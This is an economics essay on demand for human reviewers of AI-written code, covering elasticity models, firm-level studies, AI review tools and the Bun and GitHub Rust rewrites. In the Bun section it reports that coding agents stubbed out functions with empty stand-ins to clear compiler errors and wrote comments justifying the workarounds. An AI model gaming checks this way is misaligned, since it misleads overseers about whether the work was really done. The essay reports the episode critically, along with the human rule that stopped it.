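# The market for human verification of AI-written code

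## What it takes to check software, and who does it

Software verification means establishing that a program does what it should and nothing harmful. People do it by reading code, running tests, writing mathematical proofs and watching the program in use. For most of the history of software, the people who wrote code also checked each other's work, so employers had little reason to pay for the two skills separately. That changed with coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. At many companies, AI now writes about half or more of the new code.

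As agents take over writing code, people who can judge it may become worth more or less, depending on whether companies typically need more of them or can leave most of the judging to software. Consider a company whose ten engineers used to spend most of the week writing code and a few hours reading their colleagues' code. Now that agents do the writing, the company may need all ten, and a few more, to judge the agents' code, and may have to pay well for the good ones. Or software may be able to do most of the judging too, and the company may keep only three engineers.

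Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people who check software to be worth more. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. Verification then becomes the scarce input, and income moves towards whoever can supply it. But they also hold that machines can take over any task that somebody can reduce to a metric, and a good deal of checking already meets that condition, such as whether the tests pass or a page loads in time. The value of human checkers therefore depends on how much of their work can't be reduced to a metric.

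### From request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order for a partial refund. Someone records this as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks, and the team discusses what it should cover. Should the shop also refund the delivery charge? What if the customer paid partly with a gift voucher? A person has to answer these questions, and the answers make up the specification even if nobody writes them down.

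*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the common pattern that the later stages follow on GitHub, the largest site for collaborative software development. A developer, or an agent directed by the developer, works on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main codebase unchanged. They save their progress in commits, which are bundles of related changes with a short description. The team can later reverse any commit. When an agent does the work, the developer decides how much to hand over, what background to supply, and when to step in.

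The next check is a set of tests, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Agents can write these too, but a person still has to decide which cases matter and what the right answer is in each. People can easily skip that decision without noticing.

The developer or agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review before it joins the main codebase. A reviewer, someone inside the team or firm with the authority to approve the change, reads it, asks for modifications and decides whether to vouch for it. Demirer and colleagues treat this step as needing a human even when an agent has produced the whole pull request unattended. In practice, human review is a custom that teams can drop. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of what coding agents produce in public, sampled 268 merged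 agent pull requests from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small and excludes private company code, and whoever set the agent going may have read the result without leaving a record.

Merging puts the change into the main codebase, and the person who merges mostly decides when to do it and how to handle conflicts with other people's work. A release packages the current code under a version number with a list of changes, and someone decides which customers get it first and how to undo it if it goes wrong. After the release, someone monitors how the software is used. If refunds jump by 8%, for example, they have to work out whether customers like the new feature or have found a way to cheat it.

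Each of these points involves judgement, and engineers disagree about how much of it belongs in review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that teams use review to share knowledge, build joint ownership of the code and show junior engineers how experienced ones think, as well as to catch defects. Houck works at DX, a company that measures developer productivity. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, wants teams to get the same benefits earlier, by designing together and programming in pairs before there is anything to review. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, would keep human review for exceptions such as fundamental changes of architecture, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could break a lot at once and changes the team is unsure about. If firms follow Laycock's advice, they could need far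 fewer hours of review but just as many people with a reviewer's judgement.

### What each kind of check can establish

Review can catch things that nobody thought to specify. For example, an experienced reader of the refund code may notice that it sends money to cards that have since expired. A completed review shows that a competent person looked at the change and found no reason to stop it, but that person may have missed something. Review also depends heavily on knowing what the change was for. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. Without a description, the reviewer has to infer the purpose from the code and can end up checking the code against itself.

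Testing shows that a program gave the expected answer on the inputs somebody tried. Tests are easy to repeat, so a team can rerun thousands of them after every change. But they don't check the program on any other inputs, and there are usually far too many to try them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. The expected answers can also be wrong. If an agent misreads the request and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, every test passes even though the code doesn't do what was requested.

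Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification, so it covers inputs that testing would leave untried. For the shop, the specification might be that, for every order and every sequence of refunds r₁, …, rₙ on it, r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ the amount the customer paid. A proof covers all orders and sequences, given assumptions about the hardware and the other software underneath. But a program that refuses every refund also meets this specification, and so does one that pays out gift vouchers in cash, which the shop's owners may regard as a serious fault. With formal verification, people judge the specification instead of the code. This saves work because a specification can be much shorter than the program, but someone still has to read it and know what the shop wanted.

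An independent auditor is a verifier who had no part in building the system and who reports to an owner, a buyer or a regulator. Like other verifiers, auditors read code, test it and sometimes prove things about it. They may also examine how the company works, including who can approve a change, what records it keeps and whether anyone follows the written procedure. An audit shows that someone with no stake in the release date examined a stated version against a stated standard. It doesn't cover anything outside the agreed scope or anything that has changed since, so it goes out of date quickly where agents merge changes all day. Independence also does little to catch a wrong specification, unless the terms of the audit allow the auditor to question it.

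### Who does the checking

Inside firms, senior engineers do much of the reviewing, because they know the system and have the authority to reject code. Testers design and run trials of the finished product. Security researchers, on staff or freelance, look for ways to make a program do harm. Anyone may use an open-source project's code and propose changes to it, and the project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, decide which changes to accept. Outside auditors check software before a sale, after an accident or when a regulator requires it. All of these people are verifiers, meaning that a verification depends on their judgement.

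Few people who check software do only that. Houck reports earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code. At that rate, a hundred developers would do as much reviewing as seven full-time reviewers, without any of them holding that job title. The official US classification of occupations lists software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers, and information security analysts, but not code reviewers or open-source maintainers. Official statistics therefore don't show how many verifiers there are or what they earn, and anyone studying this market has to work from company records, job advertisements and the pay of related occupations.

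In a study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that code review limits the gains from coding agents. In an industry survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026), though a vendor of AI review tools sponsored that survey.

### How much code AI now writes

Published figures for the share of code written by AI range from about a fifth to more than nine tenths, largely because they count different things. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes noted in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

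The highest figures come from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026 were attributable to its Claude models, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase, according to an amended securities filing that the Chinese financial site 金融界 covered in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). "Contributions" may not mean merged lines, so the two figures can't be safely compared. The method of counting can change the result substantially. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing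 90% of the company's code. It estimated the share at about 50% of merged lines at the time, and nearer 90% with throwaway scripts included.

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024. Its engineers review this code, The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

For a wider range of companies, the best source is probably DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which puts the share of code written by AI at 52.7% across more than 500 organisations in April to June 2026, up from 24% two quarters earlier. The figure comes from a survey in which developers estimate how much of their code AI generated without major human rewrites, as DX's newsletter, Engineering Enablement, explains in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). The researchers interpret the answers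 more as the share of coding work that people delegate than as a count of output. Developers who think their managers want to see AI use may overstate it, and the estimates may miss code from agents that run entirely on their own. The sample also leans towards firms that pay to measure their engineers. An older survey by the code-analysis company Sonar put the share at 42% for 2025, using a looser definition that included code AI had "significantly assisted".

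Amplifying counts pull requests instead. Of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests it sampled, 21% carried a visible sign of an agent. For all of October 2026, the share was 30.1% across 32 programming languages. Both figures are minimums, since many tools leave no sign and some ways of merging remove it.

Merged lines and pull requests are better measures of the need for checking than the broader counts, which include throwaway scripts that nobody reviews. AI's share is large by either measure, and DX's figure more than doubled in half a year.

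### What the economics turns on

Demand for code review is a derived demand, meaning that it comes from demand for something else, just as demand for bricklayers comes from demand for houses. Building more houses takes more bricklaying, unless builders switch to prefabricated walls.

Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it lowers demand for the other, as with margarine and butter. Code and human checking are probably complements, because cheaper code means more code to check. Automated checking is at least partly a substitute for human checking. AI makes both code and automated checking cheaper, so reasonable people can look at the same tools and predict opposite outcomes for the same workers.

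The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Below 1 they are hard to swap. A bakery that doubles its flour and keeps its one small oven bakes hardly any more bread. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 between what the earlier, AI-assisted stages of software production turn out and the human effort that follows. To see how tight that is, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity). The standard formula for output is then

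Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ. With H fixed, twice the code gives 21% more finished software. Ten times the code gives 26% more, and no quantity of code, however large, gives more than that. If σ were 2, ten times the code would give more than four times the output. The estimate covers tools from 2022 to 2026 and all the human work downstream, including the handling of releases, so it is an imperfect guide to checking alone. It could also rise as agents get better at the later stages.

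The elasticity of demand for software, η, is the percentage by which the quantity buyers want rises when the price falls by one percent. Elasticity is close to zero for table salt and can be well above 1 for holiday flights. If the price of software halves and η is 0.5, buyers buy 41% more software and spend 29% less in total. If η is 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much.

The supply of skilled verifiers responds slowly to pay, because people learn to judge code largely by writing and repairing it, which takes years. Catalini and colleagues describe expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work, which agents are now taking over. Pay for verifiers could therefore stay high for years before many new ones arrive, and a student who starts today has to guess what machines will still be unable to check by then.

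## How cheaper code changes the demand for human checking

Cheaper code affects the demand for human checkers in two ways. Finished software becomes cheaper, so buyers want more of it, and more software needs more checking. Firms also use more code and less human effort to make each piece of software. A team that used to spend two days studying a design before building it may now have agents build three versions and keep the one that works best. Firms want more checkers only if the growth in software outweighs the drop in human effort per piece.

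### When demand for checkers rises

Suppose that finished software takes only code and human checking, and let s be code's share of the total cost. For small changes, the elasticity of demand for checking with respect to the price of code is

s(σ − η)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and checking and η is the elasticity of demand for software. The formula gives the percentage change in demand for checking when the price of code rises by one percent. A negative value therefore means that cheaper code raises demand, which happens only if η is larger than σ.

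To see why, take s = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and a 10% fall in the price of code. Suppose first that buyers want the same amount of software as before. Code is now 10% cheaper relative to checking, so firms lower the ratio of checking to code by 0.25 × 10% = 2.5%. Because firms spend the same amount on each input, they do this by using 1.25% more code and 1.25% less checking. But finished software is also 5% cheaper, since code was half its cost. If η is 1, buyers want 5% more software, which takes 5% more of both inputs, so demand for checking rises by 5% − 1.25% = 3.75%. If η is 0.1, buyers want only 0.5% more software, so demand for checking falls by 1.25% − 0.5% = 0.75%.

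Larger price falls change s, so calculating their effect requires the full production function. The table starts from the same values (s = 0.5, σ = 0.25) and holds verifiers' pay constant.

| Fall in the price of code | Demand for checking, η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8% | +3.9% | +9.5% |
| 50% | −4% | +25% | +70% |
| 90% | −10% | +70% | +244% |
| Code becomes free | −13% | +100% | +404% |

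With η at 1, demand for checkers can at most double, however cheap code gets. Buyers spend the same total on software whatever its price, and checking can at most rise from half of that total to all of it. Most of the increase comes early. After a 90% fall in the price of code, code makes up only about 15% of the cost of software, so further price cuts save little.

Many ordinary goods have an η above 0.25. Bessen (2026) notes in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that employment of software developers reached record levels after three years of AI use. That fits a fairly high η, but employment could have grown for other reasons, and a record number of developers doesn't establish record demand for checking. The value of σ matters just as much. If σ were 2 and η were 1, a 10% fall in the price of code would cut demand for checkers by 5%.

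The calculation also rests on some assumptions that may fail in practice:

- Firms can hire as many verifiers as they want at the current rate of pay. If the number of verifiers can't grow at all, pay rises instead. With η at 1 and a 90% fall in the price of code, it rises by about 79%.
- Firms pass their savings on to buyers. A firm that keeps the savings as profit sells no more software than before, and so needs slightly less checking.
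- Code stays equally good. If cheap code has more faults, each piece needs more checking, which raises demand even when buyers want no extra software.
- Checkers work at the same speed. If new tools let each of them check 10% more, the hours that firms want fall by 3.75% when η is 1, which cancels the gain from code that is 10% cheaper.

### What an extra checker is worth

In the short run the number of verifiers can hardly change, so it's useful to ask what happens when code becomes plentiful and human effort stays fixed. With the production function from the previous section (equal weights, σ = 0.25), ten times the code yields only about 26% more finished software. The marginal product of human effort, meaning the extra software from one more unit of it, is

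½(Y/H)⁴

The marginal product of human checking starts at 0.5. When output Y rises to 1.26 and the amount of human checking H stays at 1, the marginal product of checking rises to about 1.26, or 2.5 times its starting value. The marginal product of code falls to about one four-thousandth of its starting value. A company in this position would gain a good deal from one more reviewer and almost nothing from one more agent writing code.

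But the 2.5 is an amount of software, while employers pay wages in money, and companies have to cut the price to sell 26% more software. If η is 1, the price falls by about 21%, and an extra hour of checking is worth about twice as much as before. If η is 0.25, the price falls by 60%, and the hour is worth the same as before. If η is 0.1, the price has to fall by 90%, and the hour loses three quarters of its value, though a company would stop producing code well before that point. The hour again gains value only if η exceeds σ, so a review bottleneck doesn't raise reviewers' pay unless buyers will also take the extra software without too large a price cut.

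### How much extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how far the extra code gets. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. The one-year gap matters because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They then compared each pair's weekly output with its output in the eleven weeks before adoption.

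The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and submit a pull request. The table shows the increase that Demirer and colleagues attribute to each generation 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the combined effect of using all three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with before |
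|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Developers may take up a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To test for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, raised commits by about 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Agents also write wordier code than people do, which probably explains part of the drop from lines to commits, but the drop from pull requests to releases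 is harder to explain that way.

The evidence on releases is weaker than the rest. Most developers had published none before adopting a tool, so the researchers had to leave them out. The 20% figure also combines very different results for different tools. The estimate was 29% for people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code and close to zero for users of GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error.

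Demirer and colleagues derived their σ of 0.25 from the autocomplete figures. They treat software production as a series of layers, each of which combines the output of the layer below with human effort. If the output of one layer grows by a factor A, then at σ = 0.25 the output of the next grows by a factor of

[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which a layer's output rises when its input from below rises by one percent. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so its effect has to work its way up through all the other layers. The researchers looked for the θ and σ that best matched the pattern, and found 0.75 and 0.25. With those values, a 228% increase in lines becomes increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% in the five layers above. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

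The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five and requires σ to be the same at every layer. The researchers call the result suggestive. The adopters in this part of the data took up autocomplete in 2022. The weights also affect the maximum gain. With θ at 0.75, unlimited code could raise the next layer's output by up to 59%, compared with 26% under the equal weights used earlier.

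With these values, the formula also implies that extra code alone could raise releases by no more than about 9.5%, but supervised agents raised them by 20%. If the model is roughly right, agents must also be doing some of the work in the later layers. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the middle layers, where supervised agents had far larger effects than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. They expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards release as agents improve. The agents in the study date from 2025, so the bottleneck has probably moved already.

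The model also favours human checkers by assigning no value to unreviewed AI output. In practice, a company short of reviewers can merge the code anyway and accept more risk.

The researchers also looked at app stores to get some idea of whether consumers want more software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled, while downloads of new extensions continued to fall.

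People may not want the new apps, or may not be able to find them among so many others. Either way, a developer has little reason to pay someone to check an app that hardly anyone uses. For this kind of software, η could be low. But app stores don't include the software that companies buy or build for their own use, which is what most professional reviewers work on.

### What firms did with their reviewers

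Chen and Stratton studied that kind of company. Their data on code, task lists and calendars comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal approval, security checks and trials took longer at some than at others, so Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that hadn't yet or never did. This works if the two groups would have developed in the same way without the tools. A firm that hurried to adopt because it was growing fast would distort the result.

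Chen and Stratton's estimates of how much more work gets finished have risen as the data has grown. Jellyfish reported on a preliminary version, covering 500 companies, in which engineers coded faster but did not ship significantly more features. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms up to March, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The effect on resolved issues, whose code is finished and in use, was too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

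*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Lines of code now rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The increase in resolved issues is on the edge of statistical significance and slightly above what the August version had ruled out. Firms may be getting better at turning code into finished work, or the agents may have improved.

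The time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled, so the longer review times probably include a lot of waiting between rounds.

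This is the best evidence so far that cheaper code raises the demand for checking, but the increase may reflect the quality of the code as well as the amount. Review labour rose by 43.4% while finished work rose by 13.7%, so each finished issue took about 26% more review than before (1.434 ÷ 1.137 ≈ 1.26). Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, and their model allows AI to affect both quality and amount. In the August version, they found no sign that the issues had become bigger.

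By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the extra demand for reviewers came from code that needed more attention, and the rest came from more software being finished. If agents wrote code that needed no more review than a person's, review labour would be up by about 14% instead of 43%. Reviewers could fairly quickly lose the extra work that bad code created.

More review doesn't have to mean more work for engineers overall, since the same people write and review. Let c be the share of coding and review hours that went on coding before agents arrived. Total hours change by

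−22.7% × c + 43.4% × (1 − c)

which is positive only if c is below 0.434 ÷ 0.661, or about 66%. In other words, total hours rise only in firms where review already took more than about 34% of them. If review took 20%, the total falls by 9.5%, and if it took 10%, the total falls by about 16%. Most firms probably started well below a third, judging by the 7% that developers in Houck's account thought ideal.

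So firms can want much more code reviewed but need somewhat fewer hours from the people who review it. Whether firms then employ fewer engineers depends on what else the engineers do with the time, such as planning new products or repairing old ones. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a sizeable loss is still possible.

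Reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching most of the extra faults. Woodruff had predicted that overloaded reviewers would start approving changes without reading them properly, but withdrew the prediction after reading the paper. He still cautions that companies that pay to measure their engineers may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of reported bugs may miss serious failures in use.

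Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. If review keeps its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, ending 2.8 times as large as in the first case. The forecast depends heavily on its model, but the gap gives a sense of how much companies could gain from faster review. They could speed up review by training more reviewers, making changes smaller and easier to read, or letting software approve more of them. Woodruff worries that they will instead approve changes with less care, because the time to approval falls whether or not anyone has understood the code.

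### The race between automating and verifying

Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from software to the whole economy, where they expect the cost of automating to fall exponentially while the cost of verifying barely changes. For example, if a piece of work costs $800 to automate and $200 to verify, and the automation cost halves every year, then after three years automation costs $100 and verification still costs $200. Verification has risen from a fifth of the total cost to two thirds, and the total can never fall below $200.

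They use the term "measurability gap" for the growing distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. In their view, it explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that wrote short pieces of code, since a person can judge the output of any of these in seconds. Some longer and riskier tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The paper calls this part of the economy the "Runaway Risk Zone", and companies have good reason to automate these tasks without checking the results.

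Expert verifiers are scarce in this account, so companies have to decide what they should look at. A common rule for allocating a limited number of hours is to rank changes by the loss that each hour of checking prevents:

value per hour = p × d × L ÷ t

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the expert finds it, L is the loss if nobody does, and t is the time the check takes. If a change to the online shop's refund system has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $200,000, and an expert would find that fault 60% of the time in a three-hour review, the review is worth $800 an hour. A change to the page layout might have a 10% chance of a $500 fault, which the expert would find 90% of the time in a half-hour review. That review is worth $90 an hour.

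Suppose the shop has one expert, who works 40 hours a week and costs $120 an hour. Checking ten refund changes takes 30 of those hours, and checking layout changes fills the rest. An extra hour would go to layout changes and be worth $90, less than the $120 it would cost, so the shop has no reason to hire. Now agents double the number of changes. Refund changes alone need 60 hours of checking, so an extra hour would go to them and be worth $800. The shop should hire another expert, even though its code is no worse than before and its current expert is just as fast.

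This changes if someone else bears the loss. If the shop's customers would suffer 90% of the damage and could not claim it back, the shop counts only $20,000 of the $200,000, and the extra hour is worth $80 to it. It then saves money by leaving the refund changes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be widespread, and want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm that unverified systems cause. Without such rules, the need for checking could grow much faster than the number of people paid to do it.

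The argument depends on the cost of verification staying high. Catalini and colleagues describe that cost as bounded by human biology and by the wait to see how a decision turns out. There is evidence for this in software. In Woodruff's account of the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and spent more time on it than before. AI-written code may also be harder for people to understand. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

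But biology limits how fast a person can understand something, and the cost of verifying software also depends on how much of it a person has to look at. The human hours needed are

N × e × h

where N is the number of changes, e is the escalation share (the fraction that a person still examines after automated checks) and h is the time a person spends on each. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a week, and a person spends an hour on every one. If agents raise this to 1,000 changes and automated checks bring the escalation share down to 10%, the company still needs 100 hours. At 2% it needs 20. The cost of verifying each change has then fallen by 98%, and nobody has learned to read any faster.

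Companies can also reduce h, for example by making smaller and better-described changes or by using formal verification. Catalini and colleagues want companies to invest in better monitoring and in tools that help people verify more. They also argue that AI keeps extending what can be measured, and therefore what can be automated. That should lower the cost of verification along with the cost of code, though perhaps more slowly.

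The biological limit is therefore a reasonable assumption about h but a doubtful one about e. Companies are already testing how low e can go. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. A company that lowers its escalation share this way saves reviewers' time immediately, but may not find out for months what those reviewers would have caught.

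## How far machines can take over the checking

Demand for human checkers could collapse even while the amount of code keeps growing, because people don't have to look at every change. If the number of changes grows by a factor n and the time per examined change by a factor k, a team that used to examine every change now needs its old number of hours times

n × e × k

where e is the escalation share. With k at 1, hours fall once e drops below 1/n. Take a team that used to review 100 changes a week at an hour each. Agents raise the number to 400, and automated checks clear all but 20% of them. The team then spends 80 hours reviewing 80 changes, a fifth less time than before, for four times as many changes.

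This saving is easily lost. Automated checks tend to clear the easy changes, so the 80 that remain are probably harder than average. If each takes 75 minutes, the team is back at 100 hours. The same happens if someone spends three minutes on each of the 400 changes separating real warnings from false ones. If the number of changes doubles every year, the share escalated to humans has to halve every year to keep the hours constant.

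Amplifying found that people reviewed 44% of public agent pull requests. A firm that went from reviewing every change to reviewing that share would save hours only if its number of changes grew less than 2.3-fold. The share is probably higher inside companies, since people still did most of the reviewing at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

### Choosing what people look at

A low escalation share is only useful if the changes that nobody reads are reasonably safe. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault and a reviewer finds 60% of the faults in the changes they read. With 100 changes a week, all of which the team reads, there are five faults and two reach users. With 400 changes there are 20 faults. Say automated checks catch half, which leaves ten. If the team picks the 80 changes it reads at random, they contain about two of the ten faults, and 8.8 faults reach users. If the team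 picks well, so that the 80 changes contain eight of the ten faults, 5.2 reach users.

In the second case, each change is safer than before, because 1.3% of changes go out with a serious fault instead of 2%. But users run into more than twice as many faults in total. To get back to two a week, the automated checks would have to catch about 81% of faults instead of half.

In the LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner reported, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, sells AI review tools. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. An engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip reviews until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer who owns the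 area review changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces.

Coding agents have also made a colleague's track record a less useful signal for reviewers, who used to skim work from people whose code could usually be trusted. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's, because nobody can tell how closely the author looked at it.

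### Tests and the rewrite of Bun

Test suites have the longest record of any substitute for human review. The May 2026 rewrite of Bun is a good example of how much developers can rely on tests when they have enough of them.

Bun, which Anthropic acquired in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated the 535,496 lines of the old version in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

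Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The first full version didn't compile, so the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform.

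At an assumed 400 lines an hour, which is fairly fast for careful work, a person would need about 1,340 hours to read as much code as the old version contained and 1,950 hours to read the new version's roughly 780,000 lines. Reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered about 14% of the new version. Sumner did read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, but most of the confidence had to come from the tests. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so the same suite could check both the old program and the new one.

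By July, two months after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, or about one for every 41,000 lines, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program did some necessary work inside a check. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the work happened only in the version developers use for debugging. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and users may find more faults, but this is a very good result for code that nobody had read in full.

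The remaining human work was mostly supervision. At one point, the agents were removing compiler errors by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins, and they wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing agents must reject such code, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner also made sure the tests were really running and decided when the result was good enough to merge.

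Bun was an unusually favourable case. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that in a rewrite the existing program acts as the specification, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. With a new product, people still have to find out what it should do, often by trial and error. Bun's team had also spent five years building up its tests. These already contained the human judgement needed for the rewrite, and the agents could reuse it at almost no cost. An old COBOL system without such a test suite would be much harder to convert safely.

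Agents can write the missing tests, but this brings back the problem of deciding what the right answers are. Microsoft tried a coding agent for ten months on the code underlying its .NET software platform. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests, and about two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. The team found that some such tests may treat incorrect behaviour as correct, and that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

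### GitHub's rewrite in small steps

GitHub's Rust rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was about the same scale, but took longer and used more human review. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) puts the new version at 800,000 lines and thinks a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks. Toub led most of it, using around $120,000 of AI and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, and teammates reviewed the changes.

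Agents translated one component at a time, and the team kept releasing the product throughout. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, that would have taken 2,000 hours, or between three and four people reading full-time for the whole project. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests. If these contained all the new code, each averaged about 6,250 lines, or nearly 16 hours of reading.

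GitHub's method gave people two more chances to catch mistakes. A reviewer could check one component without understanding the whole system. Users also ran the finished components while agents translated the rest, so a fault would often show up when only a small part of the code had changed. Bun's new version arrived all at once, and its team relied first on the tests and then on early users.

Both projects used very few human hours for the amount of code involved. But both also had an old program to compare against, so they are weak evidence of how cheaply a firm can check software that does something new.

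### AI review

An AI reviewer takes the changed code, often with the rest of the codebase and the team's written rules, and lists suspected faults. A review with no comments doesn't certify the code, because the reviewer may have missed a fault. Its value depends on how many real faults it finds and how much time people spend on false alarms.

The available measurements suggest that AI reviewers find many faults, but miss too many for people to rely on them alone yet. *Atlas expedition* (2026), a compilation of published results, reports that the best tool in a benchmark of 200,000 pull requests scored 51.7% on a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of warnings that were right. According to Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), developers turned 33% of 180,739 AI suggestions into code, and the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% in eight months. Such a fast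 rise suggests the tools are getting better, although Kodus sells AI review, and developers can reject a correct suggestion or accept a useless one.

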